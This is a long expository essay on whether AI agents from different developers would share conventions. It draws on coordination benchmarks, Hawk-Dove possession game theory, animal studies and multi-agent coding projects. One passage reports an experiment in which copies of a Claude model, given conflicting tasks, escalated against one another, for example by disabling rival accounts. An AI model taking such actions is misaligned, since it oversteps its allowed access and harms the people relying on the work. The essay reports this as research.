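People who play Hanabi often agree on conventions before they start, without practising together. A neural network cannot directly use a written agreement, but a language model can turn the agreement into a program. Chirra and colleagues gave some of their agents the Level 1 rules of the H-group, the conventions that the Will-Hanabi bot also follows. They then used the programs to guide neural networks, which appear in the last two rows.

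| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | Imitators of people | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra with written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
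| Network guided by Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Agents trained by reinforcement learning had scored less than 6 with the bot, so even the programs written without the rules did well by comparison. With the rules, Fable came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The same rules hardly changed Astra's score with the imitators and seem to have lowered Fable's slightly. A program that follows Level 1 strictly may not work well with partners trained on a mixture of techniques.

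The written rules also led Astra's programs to use the finesse, a move that prompts a player to play a card no one has given a hint about. In three-player games, the programs began a finesse at 43% of opportunities and completed it at 32%. They never completed one without the rules.

The programs were weaker than trained networks with their own partners, probably because it is hard to write down how beliefs should change over a long game. The hybrid method therefore trains a network by self-play, with a high entropy bonus, and adds

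0.2 × the average of −log π(a | τ)

to the quantity that training minimises. Here a is the move that the program would make after history τ, and π is the network's policy. The penalty is small when the network already favours the program's move and large when it gives that move a low probability. Self-play still improves the network's skill, but the program influences which conventions it settles on. The resulting networks scored higher with the bot than the bot does with itself.

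### Why the two studies differ

Both groups of researchers asked for programs that would work with strangers, so the stated objective does not explain the difference in their results. Newer models explain part of it. When Chirra and colleagues had Astra write each program in one attempt, without running it, its cross-play score was still higher than that of the best conventional method they tested in nine of ten settings. Repeatedly testing and revising the programs improved on the single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models and ten settings. In nine-card Yokai, for example, it raised Astra's score from 5.7 to 7.3.

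The choice of game also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies, and in both games the reliable way to share information loses 5 points. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it seldom gave up those points to remove the wall. But the program it wrote in one attempt for the small kitchen with a button scored 130 in cross-play. One possible reason is that Cat and Dog has a ready-made alternative signal, the light, whereas a cook already has the button and would have to invent a private signal. Partners in the kitchen also have many chances to recover from a misunderstanding. Nobody has yet reported how the newer coding agents do in the tunnel, on the bridge or in Cat and Dog, where a single wrong assumption can decide the game.

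The models may have read about the test games, which could have inflated the newer results. However, Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens and still outperformed the earlier methods in all of them. The two Claude models that Chirra and colleagues questioned named all six, but neither could draw any of them correctly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where Astra scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play. Memorised solutions therefore probably do not explain most of the improvement.

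More general shared knowledge probably does help. Models correctly answered 83% to 89% of questions about the H-group's conventions, which may be why some did fairly well with the bot before anyone supplied the rules. Knowing the rules was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 83% of the questions correctly but scored only 7.42 with the bot before it received the rules in writing. People also draw on common knowledge when they meet strangers, so relying on it is not cheating, but the results may not carry over to partners with a different background.

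More capable models do not avoid private conventions by default either. When Chirra and colleagues repeated the OvercookedV2 experiment with instructions to maximise only the self-play score, more capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. A developer who asks a strong model for the best-performing team may get more specialised conventions than a weaker model could have devised.

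### Conventions that form in groups

Language models can also develop conventions through repeated interactions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired models at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. A pair gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each model saw only its own recent rounds. Whole populations came to use a single name without central direction.

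Some populations settled on particular names more often than chance would predict, even when single models had shown no initial preference, so the interaction itself can produce a bias. A committed minority that kept using another name could also lead the rest of the population to adopt it.

The agents in these experiments have a history together, whereas zero-shot coordination concerns agents meeting for the first time. A population that has settled on a name resembles a finished self-play run, and a newcomer from another population may have learned a different name. A bias shared by all copies of a model would make separate populations of that model more likely to agree, but they might still disagree with models from another developer.

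## Possession as a convention between owner and intruder

In the naming experiments, the agents had nothing to gain from one name over another. A rule about who keeps a contested resource is different because the outcome usually favours one side. Suppose two delivery robots both need the next hour at a charging bay, and one is already parked there when the other arrives. Either could give way, but if neither does, they push each other until one breaks down.

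### The Hawk-Dove game with roles

Biologists model such contests with the Hawk-Dove game. Two players contest a resource worth V, and each either fights (Hawk) or yields (Dove). If only one fights, that player takes the whole resource. If both yield, each gets half. If both fight, each is equally likely to win V or to be injured and lose C. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2022) uses the standard payoffs, shown here with example values of V = 4 and C = 10.

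| First player | Second player | Average payoff to the first player | With V = 4 and C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights | Fights | (V − C)/2 | −3 |
| Fights | Yields | V | 4 |
| Yields | Fights | 0 | 0 |
| Yields | Yields | V/2 | 2 |

If V is greater than C, fighting is the better choice whatever the other player does. If V is below C, players who ignore any difference between them are in equilibrium when each fights with probability V/C, which is 0.4 here. Against an opponent who fights with probability p, fighting earns −3p + 4(1 − p) and yielding earns 2(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.4, where each earns 1.2. Both players then fight in V²/C² of contests, or 16%. Their combined payoff is 4 unless both fight, which reduces it by 10, so it averages 4 − 0.16 × 10 = 2.4.

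Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, let the players base their choice on a difference between them, such as which one found the resource first. They assume that both players can see the difference and that it affects neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight. When V is below C, two opposite conventions are then stable, meaning that a rare individual who behaves differently does worse than the rest of the population:

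- **Owner-respect convention:** fight if you hold the resource, yield if you do not. Biologists call this the Bourgeois strategy.
- **Mirror convention:** yield if you hold the resource, fight if you do not. Biologists call this anti-Bourgeois, or paradoxical.

Under owner-respect, the owner fights and the intruder yields. The owner gets 4 and would get only 2 by yielding, while the intruder gets 0 and would average −3 by fighting, so neither gains by breaking the rule. The same is true of the mirror convention, in which the intruder fights and the owner yields. If each player is the owner half the time, either convention gives both players an average of 2.

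Agents score poorly when one follows each convention. When the owner-respecting agent holds the resource, both fight and average −3. When the mirror agent holds it, both yield and get 2. Each agent therefore averages −0.5, less than if both had ignored who the owner was.

| Pairing | Contests in which both fight | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with the same convention | 0% | 2 |
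| Two agents that ignore roles | 16% | 1.2 |
| An owner-respecting agent and a mirror agent | 50% | −0.5 |

Neither rule meets Lewis's requirement that each party wants the others to conform. An intruder who yields would prefer that the owner break the rule and yield too, because the intruder would then get 2 instead of 0. Both rules still meet the weaker definition of convention, which suits trained agents.

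Both conventions also depend on the threat of a fight. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that either convention is stable only if fighting does enough damage, although no one fights in a population that follows it. Once two self-play agents have learned to respect owners, they get little further practice at handling a challenge, so they may respond badly to a stranger who makes one.

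### When two agents identify different owners

*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) points out that the classical model assumes both players can always tell who the owner is. The possession cue is the observable fact that decides who counts as the owner. One robot might treat whoever arrived first as the owner of the charging bay, while another treats whoever has a booking as the owner. Both respect owners, but if the robot with the booking arrives second, they may disagree about who the owner is.

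Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment that created such a disagreement between swallowtail butterflies. Males occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop normally retreats without a long contest. A researcher named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought for a long time and injured each other. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) reports that Gilbert never published the study because a virus killed his butterflies, so the evidence is second-hand.

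The primatologist Hans Kummer put a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, so both males had seen who came first. When the second male entered the enclosure, he avoided a conflict. Kummer then reversed the males' roles with another female, and the newcomer again held back. Because each male gave way once, a fixed difference in strength cannot explain both results.

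The standard payoffs are enough to work out how often two agents must agree on the owner. The following threshold is an original calculation, not a result from the biological literature. Suppose both agents respect owners but use different cues, and they identify the same owner in a share q of contests. Suppose also that their disagreements fall equally both ways. In half of them each agent thinks it is the owner, so both fight, and in the other half each thinks the other is, so both yield. They then fight in (1 − q)/2 of all contests, and each averages

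V/2 − (1 − q)C/4

With V = 4 and C = 10, this is 2 − 2.5(1 − q). Agents that ignore roles fight in V²/C² of contests, so using the cues is better only if (1 − q)/2 is less than V²/C². That condition is the same as

q > 1 − 2V²/C²

which here is 0.68. Agents that agree on the owner 90% of the time average 1.75. If their cues are unrelated, they agree half the time and average 0.75, well below the 1.2 they could get by ignoring roles. At q = 0 the average is −0.5, as when an owner-respecting agent meets a mirror agent.

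The more damaging fights are, the more closely agents must agree on their roles for the convention to help. If C rises to 40, the threshold is 0.98, because agents that ignore roles would then fight in only 1% of contests. If C is 5, agents that ignore roles fight so often that even very unreliable cues are an improvement.

A pair can also get stuck with cues that are too unreliable. An agent that thinks it is the owner meets a partner who yields with probability q. Fighting earns it 4q − 3(1 − q) and yielding earns 2q, so fighting is better when q is above 0.6. An agent that thinks it is the intruder does better by yielding when q is above 0.4. So when q is between 0.6 and 0.68, neither agent gains by being the only one to abandon its cue, although they would both do better if both ignored roles.

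The threshold changes if one kind of disagreement is more common than the other. Only contests in which both agents claim the resource do damage, and these must make up less than V²/C², or 16%, of all contests. If every disagreement is a double claim, the agents have to agree more than 84% of the time. Agents that yield when in doubt can disagree much more often, at least where they can split a resource that neither claims.

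Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish cues that poorly predict who would win a fight from cues that the contestants misread. Horn size may be a poor guide to which ram would win, but it can still settle contests if both rams can see whose horns are bigger. Fights become likely when each ram thinks its own horns are bigger. By the same reasoning, a clear but arbitrary possession cue could work better than a more relevant one that agents often misread.

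### Whether owner and intruder are interchangeable

Agents that agree on who the owner is still need to agree on whether the owner keeps the resource. In the simple game, swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" changes none of the payoffs, so the swap is a symmetry, like swapping left and right in the corridor. It turns owner-respect into the mirror convention, in which the owner gives way to the intruder. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* calls this a "fundamental symmetry" of the game and concludes that only a difference between owners and intruders from outside the game can explain why the mirror convention is nearly absent in nature.

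If the roles affect nothing else, no learning rule that ignores labels can favour respecting owners over the mirror convention. In other-play, for example, an agent that respects owners would practise with a copy that does the same half the time and follows the mirror convention the other half. It would average (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so training would discourage it from using the roles.

Many real differences between owner and intruder could break the tie. An owner may value the resource more because it has already explored the territory or built a nest there. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) reviews the explanation that a displaced owner must settle in again, while an intruder has to settle in either way. Another explanation is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. The economist Herbert Gintis used this effect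 to explain respect for property. If giving something up hurts the owner more than getting it would please the intruder, the owner has more reason to fight.

Suppose the resource is worth 5 to its owner and 3 to an intruder, C is 10, and everyone begins by fighting 40% of the time in either role. An owner then averages 2 by fighting and 1.5 by yielding, while an intruder averages 0.4 by fighting and 0.9 by yielding. Owners gain by fighting more and intruders by fighting less, so behaviour moves towards respect for owners. Maynard Smith and Parker prove a similar result for contests of endurance, in which the player who persists longer wins and the time spent reduces both players' payoffs.

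Once everyone follows the mirror convention, it stays stable even when the values are unequal. An owner who refused to yield would average (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, which is worse than yielding and getting nothing. The difference in value mainly affects which convention a population reaches first, and it favours whoever values the resource more. That may be the intruder, such as a robot that arrives at the charging bay with a nearly flat battery, in which case the same reasoning supports the mirror convention.

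A large enough advantage in fighting does rule out the mirror convention. With the original V and C, an owner who wins a share x of fights averages 4x − 10(1 − x) by resisting. This is positive when x exceeds 5/7, so owners who win more than about 71% of fights would stop yielding.

Fabbri and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to test whether possession works differently from an arbitrary label. Participants played the Hawk-Dove game for tokens. In three versions, one player in each pair began with the tokens, having received them as a gift, found them in a treasure hunt or worked for them. In two others, the players had only colour labels, which they received arbitrarily or earned. Players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the tokens. In the versions with a possessor, groups sometimes settled on the convention that the other player yields to the possessor, but never on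 the reverse.

The result shows that adults do not treat possession as just another label. It doesn't show why, because the participants had lived all their lives under laws and customs that protect owners, and may have followed those habits even though Fabbri and colleagues removed legal enforcement from the game. Studies that Fabbri and colleagues cite found that young children also defend what they hold and respect what others hold, but the children may have learned this from the people around them.

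### The argument that the mirror convention defeats itself

The most common explanation for the rarity of the mirror convention is that the resource would change hands at every meeting. An intruder who takes it becomes the owner and then has to give it up to the next intruder. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this an "infinite regress" in 1982 and argued that animals following such a rule would spend all their time moving and have none left to breed.

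Repeated meetings also break the symmetry between the owner and intruder labels. A symmetry has to preserve how one situation leads to the next. The winner of a contest is the owner at the next meeting, but swapping the labels would make the winner the intruder. If the pair loses 1 point at each handover, the mirror convention gives each player an average of 1.5 points per meeting and owner-respect gives 2. Designers without shared labels could then all choose owner-respect because it scores higher, just as they could all choose the 0.9 lever.

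In evolution, a change in one animal's behaviour has to benefit that animal while the rest of the population stays the same, or it won't spread. An owner who refuses to give way under the mirror convention gets into a fight, which may harm it far more than giving way would. A convention can therefore persist in a population even if designers comparing whole conventions would reject it for its low score.

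Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested the infinite regress argument with a model in which two players meet again with a fixed probability and lose some payoff when they take or give up the resource. When that probability was above thresholds that depend on these losses, owner-respect could become the only stable convention. In other cases the mirror convention survived. When fighting reduced payoffs only slightly, repeated meetings could even make the mirror convention stable where, without them, the only stable strategy was to always fight. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt conclude that infinite regress is "no panacea".

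A simplified calculation, not from their paper, helps explain this. Suppose handovers are free and whoever has the resource after each meeting earns 4. Under owner-respect, an intruder who wins one fight keeps the resource at every later meeting. If the pair expects n meetings in total, winning is worth 4n and losing gives −10, so a challenge is worthwhile on average when n is above 2.5. Under the mirror convention, an owner who gives way gets the resource back next time, so it has less reason to fight. Repetition by itself can therefore weaken owner-respect and support the mirror convention. Infinite regress favours owner-respect only through the losses that handovers cause.

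Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, raises a related objection to treating V and C as fixed. In a population that respects owners, winning a territory is worth more because the winner is likely to keep it. Losing a fight does less harm to an animal without a territory, since it has little chance of breeding anyway. Both effects make V less likely to be below C. If vacant territories are very rare, animals without one have almost nothing to lose, so they fight owners instead of respecting possession. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

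The effect arises when a rule puts the same individuals on the losing side for the rest of their lives. Rules based on adult body size or long-term ownership can do this. A rule that the older animal wins does not, since young animals will win when they are older. Grafen accepts that respect for ownership can settle less important contests, such as those between speckled wood butterflies over patches of sunlight that soon disappear. Under the ranking rule in Huang and Wu's model, each agent fights those ranked below it and yields to those above. This rule avoids fights as effectively as a possession rule does, but the lowest-ranked agent always yields, which is the situation Grafen describes.

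Yee proves that owner-respect is stable however rarely an agent is the owner. With one plot of land for every four agents, for example, a typical agent is the owner in only about a fifth of its contests. The proof does not answer Grafen, because it keeps V and C fixed and gives every agent the same chance of owning land, and so excludes the permanent losers in Grafen's argument. Yee also compares owner-respect only with always fighting, always yielding and mixtures of these, so the proof cannot explain why owner-respect should win out over the mirror convention.

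Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, built a model in which the value of a territory and the loss from fighting depend on how everyone behaves. Animals without a territory either wait for an owner to die or challenge one. As intruders become more aggressive, more of them die in fights, so the survivors can expect a vacancy sooner and have more reason to wait. Owners, meanwhile, have more reason to defend a territory, because with fewer intruders they can expect to keep it longer.

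In this model, the mirror convention was stable under every set of conditions that made full respect for owners stable, but populations rarely reached it. Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of death rates, fight risks and meeting rates, and started each population with everyone always fighting. The fighting continued in 398 cases, the population reached full or partial respect for owners in 592, and it reached the mirror convention in 10. In those 10 cases, owners' death rate from causes other than fighting was on average 44 times that of animals without territories.

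Under partial respect, owners always defend and intruders sometimes challenge them. In one example, intruders challenged in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23% when some were stronger and always beat weaker ones. Strong animals tend to end up as owners, which gives intruders a reason for caution, but in this model differences in strength mostly reinforced a respect for owners that also evolved when all animals were equally strong.

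These results depend on the starting point, since a population that already followed the mirror convention could keep following it. The model also relies on deaths, births and vacant territories, so it does not directly predict the behavior of software agents whose designers choose how they are trained.

Animal studies support the model's main prediction, though less clearly than the number of cases suggests. Fabbri and colleagues count 84 species in which intruders respect ownership in the survey by Kokko and colleagues, who knew of only two reports of owners giving way to intruders, in a social spider and a captive fish. However, owners may win because they are stronger. One experiment with speckled wood butterflies found that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that contests began immediately, which doesn't look like respect for owners. But counting only fights can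 understate respect for owners. A study of cichlid fish left out cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight, which were 95% of the total.

### Shared rewards and mutual yielding

The theory of zero-shot coordination assumes that agents share every reward, but the players of a Hawk-Dove game do not. If one company owns both robots and cares only about their combined charge, the robots can both yield and split the hour, getting 2 each, as much as under either convention. This solution needs no roles and stays the same under any relabelling, so designers who use other-play should all be able to find it.

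If two robots have separate interests, one can exploit mutual yielding by fighting. Against a robot that always yields, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Repeated meetings may not prevent this. In the simulations in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019), sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the two animals were similar in strength. In most other conditions, one animal came to dominate the other. The model has no owners, so it does not test sharing against a convention based on possession.

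Many resources also cannot be split. If each robot needs the full hour and the bay stands empty when both yield, the payoff for mutual yielding falls from 2 to 0. Self-interested robots that ignore roles would then fight with probability 4/7 and average 0. Robots with a shared reward could do better by fighting with probability 2/7, but would average only about 0.57. Either convention still gives 2, so having one helps much more than it does when the hour can be divided. A clash between the conventions is also worse, averaging −1.5, because the robots now earn nothing when both yield.

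Most cases probably lie between these extremes. In Fabbri and colleagues' experiment, players who shared the tokens incurred a penalty, which represented the trouble of managing something jointly and the weaker incentive to invest in it.

### Unequal stakes and different ideas of fairness

When the stakes are equal and each agent is equally likely to arrive first, possession works like a coin toss that both can see. It decides who gets the resource and favours neither agent in the long run. When the stakes are unequal, designers may disagree about which rule is fair. If an hour in the bay is worth 4 to the parked robot and 6 to the newcomer, one designer might let the first arrival keep the bay, while another might give it to whichever robot benefits more.

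*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies such conflicts in games where several outcomes are good for both players but each player prefers a different one. In its simplest example, two players must choose the same option. Option B gives one player 4 and the other 1, option S gives both 2, and a mismatch gives both nothing. B has the higher total, 5 instead of 4, while S is better for the player who gets less under B. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle, but agents trained on different principles fail to match. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

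Pairs of agents trained separately, and then agents from different pairs played together. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, they usually cooperated. In two games with competing fair outcomes, their scores fell slightly if they had trained on the same principle and sharply if they had trained on different ones.

One of the harder games is played on a grid with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. A disagreement coin goes to a single player. Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but a principle that also accounts for inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

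Each agent cooperates as long as its partner follows a principle the agent accepts, and otherwise punishes it. Stastny and colleagues compared agents that accept only one principle with norm-adaptive agents, which have a list of acceptable principles and can follow different ones in different circumstances. If a norm-adaptive agent detects its partner following another principle on the list, it chooses again from the list instead of punishing. In the table, 1 is the best possible score under one of the two principles, and 0 means that cooperation failed.

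| One player accepts | Other player: highest total | Other player: less inequality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different principles scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped principles, probably because the two players benefit differently from the cooperation coin. If the advantaged player cares only about the total, it punishes its partner for taking a disagreement coin. After the swap, the advantaged player would tolerate this, but its partner never takes one. Similarly, an owner-respecting agent and a mirror agent fight in one arrangement of roles and both yield in the other.

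Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But an agent that accepts either principle will follow the one its partner insists on. A designer therefore has a reason to build an inflexible agent, and if both designers do so with different principles, their agents fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues consider this a basic trade-off between cooperating with more partners and resisting exploitation. Their agents knew each other's rewards and chose from a short list of principles that the researchers had written. Real agents may not know each other's rewards or have such a list to choose from.

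In the Hawk-Dove game with equal stakes, an agent can safely learn whether its partner follows owner-respect or the mirror convention and adopt the same rule. Either rule gives it an average of 2 if it is the owner half the time. But if it also adapts to a partner that always fights, it yields every time and gets nothing.

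## Whether possession conventions would be shared across developers

Agents from two developers can clash over possession because they disagree about whether the owner keeps the resource or about who the owner is. Agents built on language models will probably agree that owners keep things, but they may well disagree about who the owner is when nothing outside the agents settles it.

### The argument for private conventions

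The results on self-play suggest that each developer's agents will have a possession rule of their own. The argument has four premises:

1. Each developer trains its agents mainly with one another.
2. That training includes contests over resources.
3. Several possession rules do equally well in that training.
4. Nothing outside the training favours one of those rules.

If all four are true, chance determines each developer's rule, just as it determines which side the corridor robots take. Suppose an agent can recognise the owner of a charging bay by who arrived first, who has a booking or who used the bay last, and that the owner can either keep the bay or give way. These options combine into six possible rules, so two developers' agents would share a rule only one time in six. Neither developer would notice a mismatch, because its own agents would never fight each other. Stastny and colleagues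 describe a similar situation in bargaining, where two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them and then deploy them without further coordination.

### Training in teams

Developers already run many agents in teams, but they may not have trained them together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that this would not last. Agents teamed only by a prompt have had no chance to settle on conventions by practising together.

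Developers now do some joint training. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the developer's description of its Kimi K2.6 agents, names a method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, in which a main agent learns to direct up to 300 subagents that work at the same time. Hayler and colleagues raise the possibility that developers also tune a model to work well with its own copies, for instance as subagents in one product. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of any model's training happens in teams. Where it happens, the team-mates probably come from the same developer, so the first premise is at least partly true.

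The second premise is weaker. When a main agent hands out the work, its subagents have little to fight over, because subagents with different tasks need no rule about who keeps a task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and replies, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An owner and an intruder from different developers are peers of this kind, so training under a leader may teach agents very little about possession.

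Anthropic also ran an experiment in which such a contest arose. According to the passage quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, the researchers started three copies of one Claude model, told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and watched them for four hours. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. *When AI Agents Clash* reports that the agents took the changes they noticed for deliberate obstruction and escalated, for example by disabling rival accounts. The agents apparently also reached a truce, judging by the title of a commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026).

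All three agents ran the same model, yet at least at first, their common training gave them no working convention for deciding who should yield. The argument for private conventions predicts instead that one developer's agents will settle such contests smoothly among themselves. But the situation was hard for any possession rule, because the three started together and each had instructions that seemed to entitle it to the program.

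### How coding agents claim tasks

Agents already compete for tasks in software projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They had no leader and no way to send each other messages. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file named after the task into a shared folder. The project used Git, which tracks changes to shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to pick another. The first agent deleted its file when it finished the task.

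Many other ways of claiming a task would work just as well. According to UT Austin course slides on Carlini's experiment, any atomic claim works, as long as the agents also keep their files apart. A claim is atomic if it either succeeds completely or fails, so two agents can't both succeed. The example in the slides is creating a folder instead of a text file. A designer could also number the tasks and give each agent every sixteenth one. An agent used to one of these systems would not recognise a claim made under another, so the third premise holds for the possession cue.

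Respecting owners can work better than the mirror convention, in which owners give way to newcomers. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and a new agent asks for it every five. If the agent at work always gives way and the newcomer starts again, nobody ever finishes. This old argument about endless handovers is stronger for AI agents than for animals because half-finished work is worth little.

Whether developers would share a convention also depends on the number of claimants. When three robots want one charging bay, "the owner keeps it" assigns the bay to one robot, while "the owner gives way" leaves the other two competing for it. Swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" therefore leaves the game unchanged only when there are two claimants. With three or more, separate designers could all choose to respect owners because that rule scores higher. A training run might still get stuck on "the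 owner gives way", but its developer would see a low score.

### What the models have read

The argument for private conventions depends on all four premises, while the argument for shared conventions requires only one strong influence that reaches every developer's agents and settles both halves of the rule. That influence could be the text that models learn from, contact between different developers' agents, published standards, or external records that settle ownership.

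Models from different developers train on much of the same text, which is good reason to expect them to agree that owners keep things. Laws, contracts and children's stories nearly all assume it. Fabbri and colleagues' human participants never settled on the mirror convention, in which owners yield, and a language model would have to depart a long way from its training text to adopt it.

The same training text gives conflicting answers about who the owner is. A park bench belongs to whoever sat down first, but a restaurant table belongs to whoever reserved it, even if someone else is already sitting there. A charging bay resembles both, so one robot could sensibly go by arrival, as in a car park, and another by booking, as in a restaurant. Models from different developers disagreed in a similar way in Hayler and colleagues' signalling games, where they called opposite codes natural and each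 had a sensible reason.

An agent that has read about a rule may not apply it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, first tried to coordinate large teams of agents. The agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time.

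Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some tried to take a lock they already held, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. In a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that the agents did not understand what holding the lock meant and that more prompting did not help. The models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about locks, a standard topic in programming.

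Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected any change based on an out-of-date version. This was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of these problems. Planners create tasks, and workers complete them without communicating with each other. Cursor got its agents to work together largely by removing their need to settle claims as equals.

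More recent agents have used a shared record on a much larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a database that could handle simultaneous entries from all of them. Anthropic chose this kind of database partly because Claude already knew how to use it, so training on common text can help agents share a tool. But one lead agent assigned work to the other 999, so the result doesn't show whether the newer models would have respected each other's claims without a lead.

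### Contact between developers' agents

Agents from different developers already work side by side. Hayler and colleagues give the example of coding software that combines models from several providers, and Lin says that Cursor picks the model best suited to each role. But the company that combines the models also assigns their roles, so the models gain little experience of open contests.

If clashes did become common, they would give developers a reason to change their rules. Suppose two developers' agents follow opposite conventions, 80% of all agents come from the first developer, and agents meet at random. With the earlier payoffs of 2 for a shared convention and −0.5 for a clash, the averages are

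first developer: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5

second developer: 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0

If the second developer switches, both developers' agents average 2 points per contest. That is a gain of 2 points for the second developer and 0.5 for the first, so the smaller developer has more reason to retrain its agents. The pressure to switch is much weaker if agents mostly meet others from their own developer, or if contests are so rare that nobody traces the losses to a possession rule.

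Agents that can talk might also agree on a rule when they meet. The closest evidence is *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 language models on mazes. Two agents each received a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the squares hidden, but together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on each move.

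Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent received both maps. In one failed game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in both notations, so neither agent noticed the mistake at first. The two notations are equally good, but even copies of the same model did not reliably use the same one.

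Davidson and colleagues estimate that two copies of a model had 40% lower odds of disagreeing than two different models, after allowing for the models' strength. When they did disagree, copies were about as likely as pairs of different models to disagree over strategy or notation. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which come from different developers, each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. However, Grok 3 mini scored nearly as well with several other developers' models as with itself, partly because it challenged wrong moves instead of deferring.

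Speaking order also mattered. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when the stronger o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. The second speaker tended to copy how the first described the maze. A single clear opening message from o3 considerably improved the play of two weaker models, even when another weak model then took over from o3.

This is encouraging for possession, since a short exchange can create a shared convention. But in the maze, neither agent stood to gain from using one notation over another. A robot with a booking would gain by opening with "bookings decide", while one that arrived first would gain by opening with "first come, first served". If the first speaker chose the rule, the robots would compete to speak first. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle the maze much better.

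People have similar difficulties when groups with different habits merge. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) had pairs of participants play a game in which one described pictures of offices and the other had to pick them out quickly. Each pair became faster as it developed its own shorthand, but performance fell when the researchers merged two groups. The participants had expected the merged groups to do better than they did, and they tended to blame the newcomers instead of the difference in shorthand. A developer whose agents fail to coordinate with a rival's might likewise blame the rival's agents for being incompetent.

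Sharing a language and a culture did not give the merged participants a common shorthand. Similarly, two models can both generally defer to owners but use different cues to identify them. The participants also wanted the same outcome, so the study does not show how merged groups handle a contest that only one side can win.

### Standards for agents

Developers could avoid the problem by publishing a common rule. Several standards for agents already exist. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the Model Context Protocol as a clean and standard way for agents to reach external tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers communication between agents.

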